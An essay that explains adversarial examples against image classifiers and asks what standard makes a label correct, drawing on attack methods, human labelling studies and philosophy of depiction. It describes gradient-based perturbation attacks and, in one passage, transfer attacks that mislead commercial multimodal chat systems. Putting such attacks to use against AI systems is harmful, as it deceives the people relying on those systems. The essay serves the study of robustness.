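# Adversarial examples and the correct label: different category boundaries or different standards of correctness?

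## Adversarial examples and two ways to read the disagreement

An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered image, chosen to make a computer program give it a label people reject. In the best-known case, a neural network, which is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then changed the image by amounts too small to see, and the same network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although people still see a panda.

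The network may have made a mistake, as most people conclude, but there are two ways to understand the case. The network may sort images into categories that differ from ours. Or different standards of correctness may apply to the network and the viewer, in which case calling the label a mistake only reflects whose standard we chose. To tell these apart, it helps to know what the network computes and how people find images like the altered panda.

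### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and in an ordinary image file each is a whole number from 0 to 255. A 224-by-224-pixel image, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. An image classifier takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. The panda network learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 classes, so its set has 1,000 labels.

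The network turns an image into a label through a long series of arithmetic operations, using multipliers (the "weights") that it learned in training. These operations produce one score for each label, and a last step converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are usually written p(c | x), the score of class c given image x. The label is the class with the highest score, and the "confidence" of 99.3% is the score of "gibbon". This description leaves open whether such a number amounts to a claim about an animal.

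Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The network gives each point a top-scoring label, which divides the space into regions, such as the panda images and the gibbon images. The category boundary is the surface where two regions meet and the top two scores tie. A boundary defined this way may or may not be in the right place. A person who sorts pictures also has a boundary, though nobody can compute it and it is presumably blurred. The clean panda photograph lies on the "panda" side of the network's boundary, and the altered one lies a very short distance away on the "gibbon" side.

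### Finding the perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who first described these cases in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the boundary directly. They took an image x and a wrong label l and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier assign l to x + r, using an approximation because an exact answer is hard to compute. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network mislabelled. In one display, they altered randomly picked photographs, and the network labelled all of them "ostrich".

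Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda with a quicker method. Training a network means lowering a cost J, which is high when the correct label gets a low score. One can also hold the network fixed and ask how J would respond to a change in the image. The answer is the gradient: for each of the numbers in the list, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the cost, and how steeply. The method keeps only the direction:

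x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the photograph, y its label "panda", θ the weights and ε the size of the step. Almost every number in the photograph goes up or down by ε at the same time. The formula only pushes the image away from "panda" and contains no reference to "gibbon". The pattern of changes is not a faint picture of a gibbon either. When the network was given the pattern alone, its top label was "nematode", with 8.2% confidence. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that people see no meaningful structure in the pattern when it is magnified.

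Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple case to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n numbers, with weights of average size m. If every number changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. Each change is tiny, but 150,528 of them can add up to a large total. If the directions are chosen at random instead, the changes mostly cancel. For weights of similar size, the typical total is then ε·m·√n, which is almost 400 times smaller. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same method to work.

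Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast in images of handwritten digits. A classifier still got 51% of the images right when they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but it got none right when they added far fainter perturbations computed for that classifier.

Later attacks mostly repeat the step. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that takes many smaller steps and clips the total change to the permitted size. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label, such as "gibbon", by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for "panda".

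The permitted size is a limit on a norm, which measures the size of a list of changes. The most common choice, the max norm (written L∞), is the size of the largest single change. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 means that every value may change, but none by more than eight of the 255 steps. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The benchmarks surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. These limits are stand-ins for "too small to matter to a viewer", but they are defined on pixel values and can be applied without consulting a viewer.

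The panda's perturbation was even smaller. Goodfellow explains in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that it changed the high-precision numbers the network takes as input, but by too little to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. The pictures printed above "panda" and "gibbon" are therefore identical, and readers of the paper have never seen the altered version.

### Images of nothing

A second kind of adversarial example doesn't start from a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) began with random images, mutated them over thousands of generations and kept those that scored highest for some class. This produced static that a network labelled as a familiar animal with over 99% confidence, and abstract patterns that scored even higher. Goodfellow reports that one network labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples "horse", with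 no search for images that would fool it.

These "fooling images" produce a different sort of disagreement from the panda. A person looking at the panda can offer a rival label, but a person looking at static would say that it shows nothing, and a standard classifier can't give that answer because it must return a label from its list. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, where they argue that training teaches these classifiers to tell object classes from one another but not from arbitrary non-objects. A confident "lion" for white noise is a discrepancy, but it is weaker evidence about where the network draws the line between lions and other animals.

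### Whether current models are still vulnerable

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0% under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Engineers can harden a network considerably by training it on perturbed images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, with a limit half as large, the four hardened classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested had accuracies between 42% and 62% under attack.

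Chat systems that accept images answer in sentences, so they are not strictly classifiers, but similar perturbations work on them. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations on publicly available image networks, mostly within 8/255, and gave the perturbed images to commercial systems whose workings they could not inspect. Techniques about a decade old were enough to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, though success varied widely. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across five newer systems: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three GPT-5.6 models.

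The benchmarks behind the classifier scores assume that the correct label for an altered image is the label of the clean image, here called the inherited label. They count an altered image as mislabelled when the classifier gives it a different label. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same practice in training on perturbed images, which replaces a human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". A robust accuracy of 75.28% therefore measures how often the classifier gives altered images their inherited labels. It measures correctness only if those labels are correct for the altered images.

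### Different categories or different standards

Goodfellow and colleagues read the panda in the first of the two ways. They wrote that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. Salvatore and colleagues make the most ambitious recent case for this reading. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, and repeated this many times to map the class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for photographs of the same class. They conclude that the network's category contains exponentially many images that people would never put there.

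The network's "cat" category is clearly too big, since most of those images look like static. But the comparison is uneven, because it draws the network's set from all possible images and the human set from photographs alone. People would also recognise a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph with grain too fine to notice. We can therefore be more confident that the gap exists than about how large it is.

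The second reading starts from the altered image. Elsayed and colleagues observe that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and that its real class is philosophically difficult to determine. If they are right, "panda" extends our labelling habits to a new kind of object, "gibbon" extends what the network learned in training, and we call "gibbon" an error because we prefer "panda". One reply is that people supplied the training labels and engineers built the network to reproduce them, so the human standard is hardly foreign to it. How far this reply succeeds depends on what the network's output means.

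Both readings are easier to assess if we separate two claims. The descriptive claim is that the network and the viewer give different labels, which anyone can check by comparing the labels. The normative claim is that one of the labels is wrong, and establishing that also requires a standard of correctness.

One can accept the descriptive claim about the panda without making a normative one. A psychologist who wants to know whether the network is a good model of human vision needs to know only that it outputs "gibbon" where people say "panda", whatever the animal's actual species. Reznik and colleagues take this approach. Their images come from an image generator, so no photographed animal determines the correct label, and they count how often a classifier's choice matches a person's. On images built to make two classifiers disagree, a classifier's choice matches a person's about as often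 as a coin toss would. This is strong evidence of a boundary mismatch, meaning that people and classifiers divide the same images differently, and it requires no view about who is right.

The normative claim can also hold on its own. Suppose viewers glimpse the altered panda for a fraction of a second and also answer "gibbon". The viewers and the network now agree, but if the right label is the name of the animal in front of the camera, they are all wrong. Elsayed and colleagues insist on this point because they wanted to make adversarial examples for people, which would be impossible by definition if an adversarial example had to depart from human judgment. They therefore define an adversarial example by the mistake it is meant to cause.

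Goodfellow and colleagues offer a standard for judging the network wrong in the original case that does not appeal to human opinion. They argue that it is not rational for a classifier to respond differently to two inputs if every difference between them is smaller than the precision with which the image was recorded. The clean and altered pandas correspond to the same 8-bit image, and one image should not be both "panda" and "gibbon". This seems to me a good argument, but it shows only that the two outputs are inconsistent. To say that "gibbon" is the wrong one, we must add that the photograph was of a panda.

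The argument also stops working at 8/255. A change of eight steps survives in the saved file, so the clean and altered images differ, and a classifier that treats them differently is responding to a real difference. Szegedy and colleagues assumed here that tiny perturbations do not normally change an image's class, and Elsayed and colleagues assumed the same of the larger perturbations in their experiment. This assumption is very plausible, but it is about what makes a label correct, and we cannot derive it from the network's outputs.

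## What can make a label correct

Some questions have a standard of correctness that nobody disputes. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a program that decides whether numbers are prime. Many people glancing at 91 would call it prime, but 91 is 7 × 13, so a program that answers "not prime" is right however many people disagree.

Altered pictures have no undisputed standard for the correct label. Because their real class is so hard to determine, Elsayed and colleagues assume in their experiment that an altered picture keeps the original's label, and they count any other label as a mistake.

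That is a sensible choice for an experiment, but researchers use at least four other standards. A label might be correct because it names the object in front of the camera, because most viewers give it to the altered image itself, because it is the most probable label given the pixels, or because the system's designers need it. All five standards give "panda" for an ordinary photograph of a panda, so researchers rarely have to say which one they mean, but the standards can give different labels for an altered image.

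### The object photographed

A label is correct by this standard if it names the kind of thing that was in front of the camera. Philosophers who study depiction, or what makes a picture a picture of one thing and not another, have found that this standard suits only some pictures. Their reasons also help in judging the labels of altered pictures.

A picture doesn't represent something just by looking like it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that a picture usually looks more like its own copies than like its subject, yet it does not represent the copies (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Depiction*, 2017). *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness* (Newall, 2011) discusses the answer of another philosopher, Richard Wollheim, which starts from "seeing-in", the experience of being aware of a marked surface while discerning something in it. But seeing something in a surface doesn't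 make the surface a picture of that thing either. You may see a face in a stain on a wall, though the stain isn't a picture, or see your friend's face in a portrait by the Florentine painter Pontormo, though the portrait is of the nobleman who sat for it.

Wollheim therefore added what he called a standard of correctness, set by the maker's intention. On his account, a surface depicts Y if and only if viewers can see Y in it and its maker intends them to. *Richard Wollheim on the Art of Painting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that the viewers must also be suitably qualified and that the painter must make it possible for them to see the picture as intended. The altered panda doesn't depict a gibbon by this standard, because viewers can't see a gibbon in it and the attacker, who wants only the label, doesn't intend them to.

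The maker's intention is a poor guide to what a photograph depicts, however. Newall points out that a snapshot may include a relative whose head bobs up at the wrong moment, and that a person can take a photograph by fumbling with a camera. Such a photograph still depicts whatever the camera was pointing at. Newall's explanation is that photographs and paintings reliably convey different kinds of information. A different scene would have produced a different photograph, but a painter can add a tree or improve a complexion, so a painting is reliable mainly about what its maker meant to convey. Newall gives the example of medical researchers who diagnosed breast disease in the model for Rembrandt's *Bathsheba*, reading the painting as if it were a photograph.

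Newall's account suggests a reply to the difficulty that Elsayed and colleagues raise. Nearly everything a viewer can see in the altered panda image still depends on the scene photographed. If a gibbon had been sitting there, the altered image would have shown a gibbon. So there is a good case for calling it a photograph of a panda, just as a lightly retouched portrait is still a photograph of the sitter. The case gets weaker as the alterations get larger, and it fails for images that an evolutionary search or an image generator made from scratch, because there was no object in front of a camera.

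Even for an unaltered photograph, the scene may not determine a single label. A photograph of a panda eating bamboo is also a photograph of bamboo, so a classifier that must return one label needs a rule for choosing between "panda" and "bamboo". In *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, Terrone observes that philosophers have mostly debated whether intentions or causal mechanisms fix a picture's standard of correctness. Terrone instead asks what the standard does, and answers that it selects the kinds, individuals, features and standpoints that matter for understanding the picture.

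### The inherited label and the consensus label

In symbols, the inherited label of an altered image x′ is c(x), the label of the clean image x. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, identified a common set of rules behind more than fifty papers on defending classifiers. The usual score in those papers is the share of images for which

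f(x + δ) ≠ y

where f is the classifier, δ is the worst perturbation the attack could find, and y is the inherited label.

By the consensus standard, the correct label for x′ is the one that most viewers give to x′ itself under stated viewing conditions. The definition has to include the conditions because people may answer differently after a brief glimpse than after a long look, and they disagree about some images however long they look. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) also allows a "garbage class" for images that people can't label, which gives viewers a suitable label for static. Newall imagines a community with a similar rule, in which painters put their pictures to a popular vote and each picture depicts whatever gets the most votes. Newall thinks a culture could adopt such a rule but knows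 of none that has, because it would stop painters from using pictures to communicate what they mean.

Using the inherited label avoids the new round of human judgments that the consensus label requires for every attack. This is harmless as long as the perturbations don't alter what people see. A researcher can test this by reversing the usual attack and looking for small changes that alter the human label but not the classifier's.

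Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, begin with a deliberately crude classifier for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier first rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white. Most pixels are already close to one or the other, so the classifier is very robust: a perturbation must change a pixel by nearly half the full range before the rounded image changes. But rounding also erases any stroke in a shade of grey on the wrong side of the threshold, even if people see it clearly. Jacobsen and colleagues show that a digit people read as a 1 and another they read as a 4 can become identical after rounding.

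They then attacked real classifiers. Given an 8, for example, their program searched the training digits with other labels and chose the one that differed from the 8 in the fewest pixels, after allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. If that digit was a 3, the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied over only the clusters needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Successful changes altered about 25 of the 784 pixels. A second version could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

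Forty people labelled the results, and all of them agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. Of the 100 digits with a few altered pixels, 48 were given a new label by at least 70% of viewers, 34 were given their original label by at least 70%, and 18 had no such agreement. By the most common answer alone, 55 labels had changed. The 0.3 version was weaker and changed 21 labels. Tramèr and colleagues, who include the same five researchers, raised the limit to 0.4 and changed 37% of the labels. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in a simple image editor, and within the 0.4 limit these edits changed the human label in 88% of cases.

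The classifiers mostly did not adopt the viewers' new labels. On the digits that the 0.4 version had changed for viewers, an ordinary classifier gave the new human label 51% of the time, and five hardened classifiers did so between 8% and 27% of the time. The clearest case is a classifier with a mathematical proof that it gives the inherited label to at least 87% of test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it guarantees agreement only with the inherited labels. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the classifier matched the inherited labels 96% of the time and the viewers' labels 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched the viewers' labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

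Tramèr and colleagues argue that constructing a good enough measure of distance between images is as hard as solving the original classification problem. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. Anyone who had it would already have a perfect classifier, since they could label each new image by copying the label of the closest known example. Limits on pixel values fall far short of this. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel is a large change when measured by pixel values, although people hardly notice it. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation no larger in total than random noise that people can't see. With a small limit, a classifier can pass the test and still be vulnerable to larger changes that don't matter to people, while a large limit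 makes some of the labels that perturbed images inherit from the originals wrong.

The digit experiments don't show that inherited labels fail at the limits in everyday use. A limit of 0.3 or 0.4 is around ten times 8/255, and a few strokes can turn one digit into another, whereas most photographs can't be changed from one category to another so easily. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether inherited labels hold at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their best hardened classifier failed to give the inherited label to 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the research team labelled the clean and altered versions of those images, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered ones. Assuming that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate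 that the average person would score 90.46% on the whole set. This means that people gave the inherited label to only about 64% of the 2,629 altered images.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the inherited label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the classifier gave the same new label as most of the labellers, so the benchmark had counted the majority human answer as an error. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

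Only three viewers, all from the research team, judged the images, and they mislabelled some of the clean versions too, so some of the 727 were probably hard to read before the attack. Even if all 727 are counted as invalid, they make up 28% of the classifier's failures, and removing them raises its score only from 73.71% to 79.49%. In the other 1,902 failures the labelled object was still recognisable, so the classifier was wrong by the consensus standard as well as by the inherited label. Inherited labels are therefore a flawed measure at 8/255, but most of the errors counted with them are real. The flaw is probably smaller for ordinary classifiers, since earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that perturbations mislead people more easily when the attacked network is hardened.

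### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker can find a successful perturbation for a randomly drawn image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that researchers were using three definitions of it, which differ in what counts as success. Let h be the classifier, c the function that gives every input its true label, and r the permitted size of the perturbation. Each definition is a probability over clean inputs x:

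- **Prediction change:** Pr[some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ h(x)]
- **Corrupted instance:** Pr[some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x)]
- **Error region:** Pr[some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

The prediction-change definition requires only that the classifier's output change, which is a descriptive claim that doesn't involve a true label. The corrupted-instance definition uses the label inherited from the original input. The error-region definition requires a true label for the altered input itself, but doesn't specify whether that label comes from the object photographed, the viewers' consensus or something else.

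The three definitions give the same result when the classifier labels every clean input correctly and inputs that are close together always have the same true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". The altered digits violate it. For example, viewers may read an altered 8 as a 3 while the classifier still labels it 8. If the viewers' labels are the truth, h(x), h(x′) and c(x) are all 8 and c(x′) is 3. The attacker has then succeeded only under the error-region definition.

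Diochnos and colleagues also consider a simple problem in which the true label is always known. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the true label is "yes" exactly when certain positions all contain a one. Suppose there are ten such positions and the classifier has learned the rule perfectly. Its risk is zero under the error-region definition, since no alteration can make it wrong. An attacker can still change its output by flipping digits, which takes 10/2 + 1/2¹⁰ flips on average for a random string, or just over five. The classifier is therefore vulnerable under the other two definitions, even though each changed answer is correct for the altered string.

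The definitions can also overstate a classifier's robustness. Suppose the true rule involves two positions, and the classifier checks those two and 98 irrelevant ones. Changing its output takes about 50 flips on average, so it appears extremely stable. But an attacker needs at most three flips on average to reach a string that it labels wrongly. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. They accept the other two as ways of estimating risk when c(x′) is unknown, as is usual with images.

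Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, also object to blaming a classifier when the true label has changed. They define an adversarial perturbation relative to a "base classifier" g, which for pictures is human vision. A perturbation δ within the permitted size is adversarial for f if

f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x), and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

Under this definition, a perturbation is adversarial when the classifier agreed with people about the clean image, then changed its answer while people kept theirs. Excluding perturbations that also change people's answer removes the unfair cases that Bartoldson and colleagues found, but it removes too much for some purposes. For example, people changed their answer for the 8 that became a 3, so a classifier that misses the change isn't counted as making an adversarial error.

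Suggala and colleagues use their definition to dispute a claim that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. If two nearby images have different true labels, an accurate classifier has to change its answer somewhere between them, which makes it less robust under the corrupted-instance definition. Under their own definition, the conflict disappears. They prove that if g always gives the most probable label, then any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial error also gives the most probable label. With inherited labels, the same result also requires that the most probable label never changes within the permitted distance of an image.

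The proof assumes that human vision gives the most probable label. Suggala and colleagues consider this reasonable because people supply the labels in many tasks. If people don't give the most probable label, the two goals differ again, and the weight on adversarial error determines whether the classifier ends up closer to the most probable labels or to people's labels.

### The most probable label

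The most probable label for an image x is the class c with the highest P(c | x), the probability that an image from a given population belongs to class c if it has exactly the same pixels as x. A classifier that always returns this label is "Bayes-optimal", and no other classifier makes fewer mistakes on that population. This definition relies on a second standard, which determines the class each image in the population belongs to. In the example below, an image belongs to the class "cat" if a cat stood in front of the camera.

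Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that each image has two features, shape and texture. The shape matches the animal 90% of the time and the texture matches it 99% of the time, and within each class the two are independent. Now take an image with a cat's shape and a dog's texture. The probability of this combination is

- for a cat: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009
- for a dog: 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099

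The odds are 11 to 1 that the animal is a dog. The best possible classifier for this population always follows texture and is wrong 1% of the time, whereas a viewer who went by shape would be wrong 10% of the time.

Suppose that an attacker gives every image a dog's texture. The texture then carries no information about the animal, so the shape is the only evidence left. The probabilities are 0.90 for a cat and 0.10 for a dog, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the animal is a cat. The most probable label is different even if every pixel is the same as before, because the image comes from a different population. If the attacker instead always gives an animal the texture of the other species, any animal with a dog's texture is a cat.

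The attacker doesn't have to alter every image. Let q be the share of images that receive a dog's texture regardless of the animal. "Cat" becomes the better answer when

0.90 × (0.01 + 0.99q) > 0.10 × (0.99 + 0.01q),

which holds once q is above about 10%. A classifier trained on untouched images and a viewer who suspects tampering could therefore give opposite labels to the same image, and each could be giving the most probable label for the population they have in mind. One of them would still be wrong about the animal. The most probable label is the best guess on the evidence, and a best guess can be false.

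The example shows that a classifier could be vulnerable to attack because it makes the best use of ordinary images, but it doesn't show whether real networks are like this. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, argue for studying that question by comparing networks with the Bayes-optimal classifier. They found that support vector machines, an older type of classifier, consistently learned to be robust from the same data, and they saw the same trend with real images. This suggests that the images alone don't explain the networks' vulnerability.

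Many adversarial examples may have no most probable label. If an image could never occur in the population, then P(c | x) is zero divided by zero for every class. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples when the population covers every possible input, but that otherwise the classifier only has to match the truth on inputs that can occur. It may return anything elsewhere, and an attacker can look for errors there. A photograph plus a pattern computed from a network's weights is plausibly an input that can't occur, at least if the population consists of untouched photographs. Adding altered photographs to the population gives the image a most probable label, but then somebody has to decide how common attacks are and what attackers do.

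### The designer's purpose

By the last standard, a label is correct if it is the one the system's designers need for that input, given the system's purpose. Gilmer and colleagues, who want research on adversarial examples to address real security problems, describe several cases where the purpose determines what counts as an error. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally may crop the video or film it from a television screen to evade a copyright filter. The altered video looks obviously different, but the filter should still match it to the original because viewers can still watch the fight. For a program that detects malicious software, the correct label depends on what the file does when it runs, and human perception may not matter at all.

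The purpose can also favour one of the other standards. If an intruder wears a convincing mask of an employee, most viewers would name the employee, but a face-recognition lock has to go by who is wearing the mask. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians who wear shirts printed with road signs. Most viewers might well label a close-up of such a shirt "stop sign", but a self-driving car shouldn't obey it. The car should stop at a junction where the wind has blown the sign over, even though its camera image shows no upright sign.

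This standard puts less emphasis on the size of the perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that attackers could defeat only with changes people can't detect, but found no compelling example. A less noticeable change may help an attacker, but the attacker can usually succeed with a visible one or start from a different image.

The weakness of judging labels by the classifier's purpose is that purposes vary and are often vague. The same classifier may serve two customers who need different answers. If someone has changed an 8 on a cheque into a 3, a bank needs the 8 that the payer wrote, while an archive that transcribes documents as they stand needs the 3. Designers may also never have thought about an input such as coloured static, in which case their purpose determines a label only if we can work out what they would have wanted. And the purpose may be to sort pictures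 as people would, in which case the correct label is again the consensus label.

### The five standards on four hard cases

The entries for purpose in this table each assume a particular job, since the image alone doesn't determine one.

| Standard | Panda with an invisible perturbation | Handwritten 8 that viewers now read as 3 | Photographed cat with a dog's texture added by an attacker | Random static that a network labels "horse" |
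|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographed | Panda, if the altered image is still a photograph | 8 | Cat | No label, because there was no object |
| Inherited label | Panda | 8 | Cat | No label, because there was no clean image |
| Consensus label | Panda | 3 | Whatever most viewers answer | "Nothing", if viewers may say so |
| Most probable label | Possibly undefined among untouched photographs; panda if the population includes many altered ones | Probably 3 among ordinary digits; 8 if enough digits have been altered this way | Dog (11 to 1) among untouched images; cat (9 to 1) if the attacker gives every image a dog's texture | Undefined if the population contains only photographs of objects |
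| Designer's purpose | Panda, for a wildlife archive | 8 for a bank; 3 for a transcription service | Cat, for a service that finds lost cats | Rejection, for a photo-sorting program |

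## Human consensus as the ground truth

Researchers call the labels they score a classifier against the "ground truth", and for pictures they usually get those labels by asking people. Agreement among those people can be evidence of what the picture shows. If nine viewers out of ten say "cat", that is a good reason to believe that a cat sat in front of the camera. Alternatively, agreement can be what makes the label correct, so that if most viewers say "cat", the right label is "cat" whatever was in front of the camera.

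The roles are easy to confuse because in ordinary cases the viewers' answer matches the fact. Plato's *Euthyphro* contains a similar problem. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it, but Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because the gods love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright generalised the dispute to whether people's best judgments track an independent fact or determine what the fact is. For pictures, the question is whether viewers say "cat" because it is a picture of a cat, or it is a picture of a cat because viewers say so. If the viewers' answer determines the fact, a classifier that disagrees with nearly everyone is wrong by definition. If their answer only tracks the fact, the classifier might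 be right and the viewers wrong.

### Colour, shape and "cat"

Colour is the standard example of something that people's responses might determine. In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts such as red. Anyone who understands the concept can know, without investigating, that a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A colour-blind viewer, or one in bad light, can still be mistaken. The claim needs an independent description of normal conditions, because it would be empty if they were just "whatever conditions make viewers right".

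Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, distinguishes two accounts of this connection. On the first, which Johnston explored, redness is a thing's disposition to look red. This makes it hard to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, since looking red is only a manifestation of that disposition. On the second, which Pettit helped to develop, redness may be an ordinary physical property, such as a pattern in the light that a surface reflects. Human responses then explain why the word "red" refers to that property. Speakers want to talk about something they have in common, so they discount some of the appearances they disagree about. Consensus thus helps to fix what "red" means, but it doesn't determine the colour of a particular tomato.

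The second account fits "cat" well. People's habits gave the word its meaning, and people chose the classes in every benchmark. This doesn't rule out people being wrong about which animals are cats, or about which animal was in front of a camera.

Wright proposed a way to tell whether judgments determine a fact or track it. He concludes that judgments of colour determine the facts and judgments of shape track them. To judge whether a surface is red, a normal viewer needs one attentive look in good light, such as daylight at noon on a cloudy summer day. Judging shape takes several looks from different positions, and even then measurement can show that the viewer is wrong. If the four sides and four angles of a tile measure equal, the tile is square however it looks. We have also learned from experience that careful viewers' judgments of shape usually match the measurements, whereas the link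 between being red and looking red is supposed to follow from the concept of red. We can therefore ask, for each kind of picture, whether anything could show that the viewers are wrong, as measurement can for shape.

### Photographs, drawings and generated images

The correct label for a photograph can often be checked against something other than human agreement. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers use for testing. One was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the snake was a sidewinder. The two species evolved the same appearance separately, and non-experts can hardly tell them apart. The team identified the snake by tracing the photograph online to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Even if a thousand ordinary viewers had agreed on the original label, they would have been wrong, so their agreement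 could only have been evidence of the correct label.

Conversely, a label can be true of the object even if viewers can't confirm it. The labels of ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, come from how the photographs were taken. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) asked one annotator to judge the labels of a sample of photographs that are hard for classifiers, without seeing any classifier's answer. The annotator judged the label wrong for 66% of the ObjectNet images they could decide. Guo warns that some of these images may show objects that nobody could recognise from the picture.

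Drawings are different, because there may never have been a cat. On Wollheim's account, depiction is partly response-dependent, a possibility that Pettit allows for. Viewers must be able to see the cat in the drawing, but the maker's intention also matters. Some questions about drawings and models, however, are about how to use words rather than what anyone sees. The annotators in Volkov and colleagues' project kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team eventually added the tags "rendition" and "reflection" to the labels, and a different decision would not have been a mistake about any photograph.

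The case for letting consensus decide the correct label is strongest for computer-generated images. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) turns real digits into short codes, changes the codes slightly and generates new digits from them. It then looks for new digits that a classifier gets wrong, such as a thin 6 labelled 1. Nobody wrote these digits, so no writer's intention can settle what they are. Five workers labelled each image, and the researchers took the majority answer as the ground truth. It is hard to see what else could make such a shape a 6. When someone requests a picture from an image generator, the request offers another possible label. But if the request was for a lynx and everybody sees a house cat, the request is a poor guide to what the picture shows.

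The workers agreed less about the groups of generated house numbers that the classifier mostly got wrong. An average of 67% of workers chose the majority answer for images in those groups, compared with 83% in the other groups. If the majority vote determines the correct label, one or two votes decide whether many of the classifier's answers in those groups count as errors.

A photograph with a small perturbation is still a photograph for most purposes, so viewers' answers are evidence about which animal was photographed. When viewers read the altered 8 as a 3, their answer is misleading evidence about what the writer wrote, but it may determine which digit the image now shows.

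### What nine raters can establish

If consensus is evidence, we can ask how strong it is. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic answer in 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers, each rater is right with the same probability, and one rater's being right has no bearing on whether another is. Let nine raters each be right 85% of the time. The majority is right if at least five of them are, which has the probability

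Σ C(9, k) · 0.85^k · 0.15^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. The five terms are:

| Raters who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 9 | 23.16% |
| 8 | 36.79% |
| 7 | 25.97% |
| 6 | 10.69% |
| 5 | 2.83% |
| Total | 99.44% |

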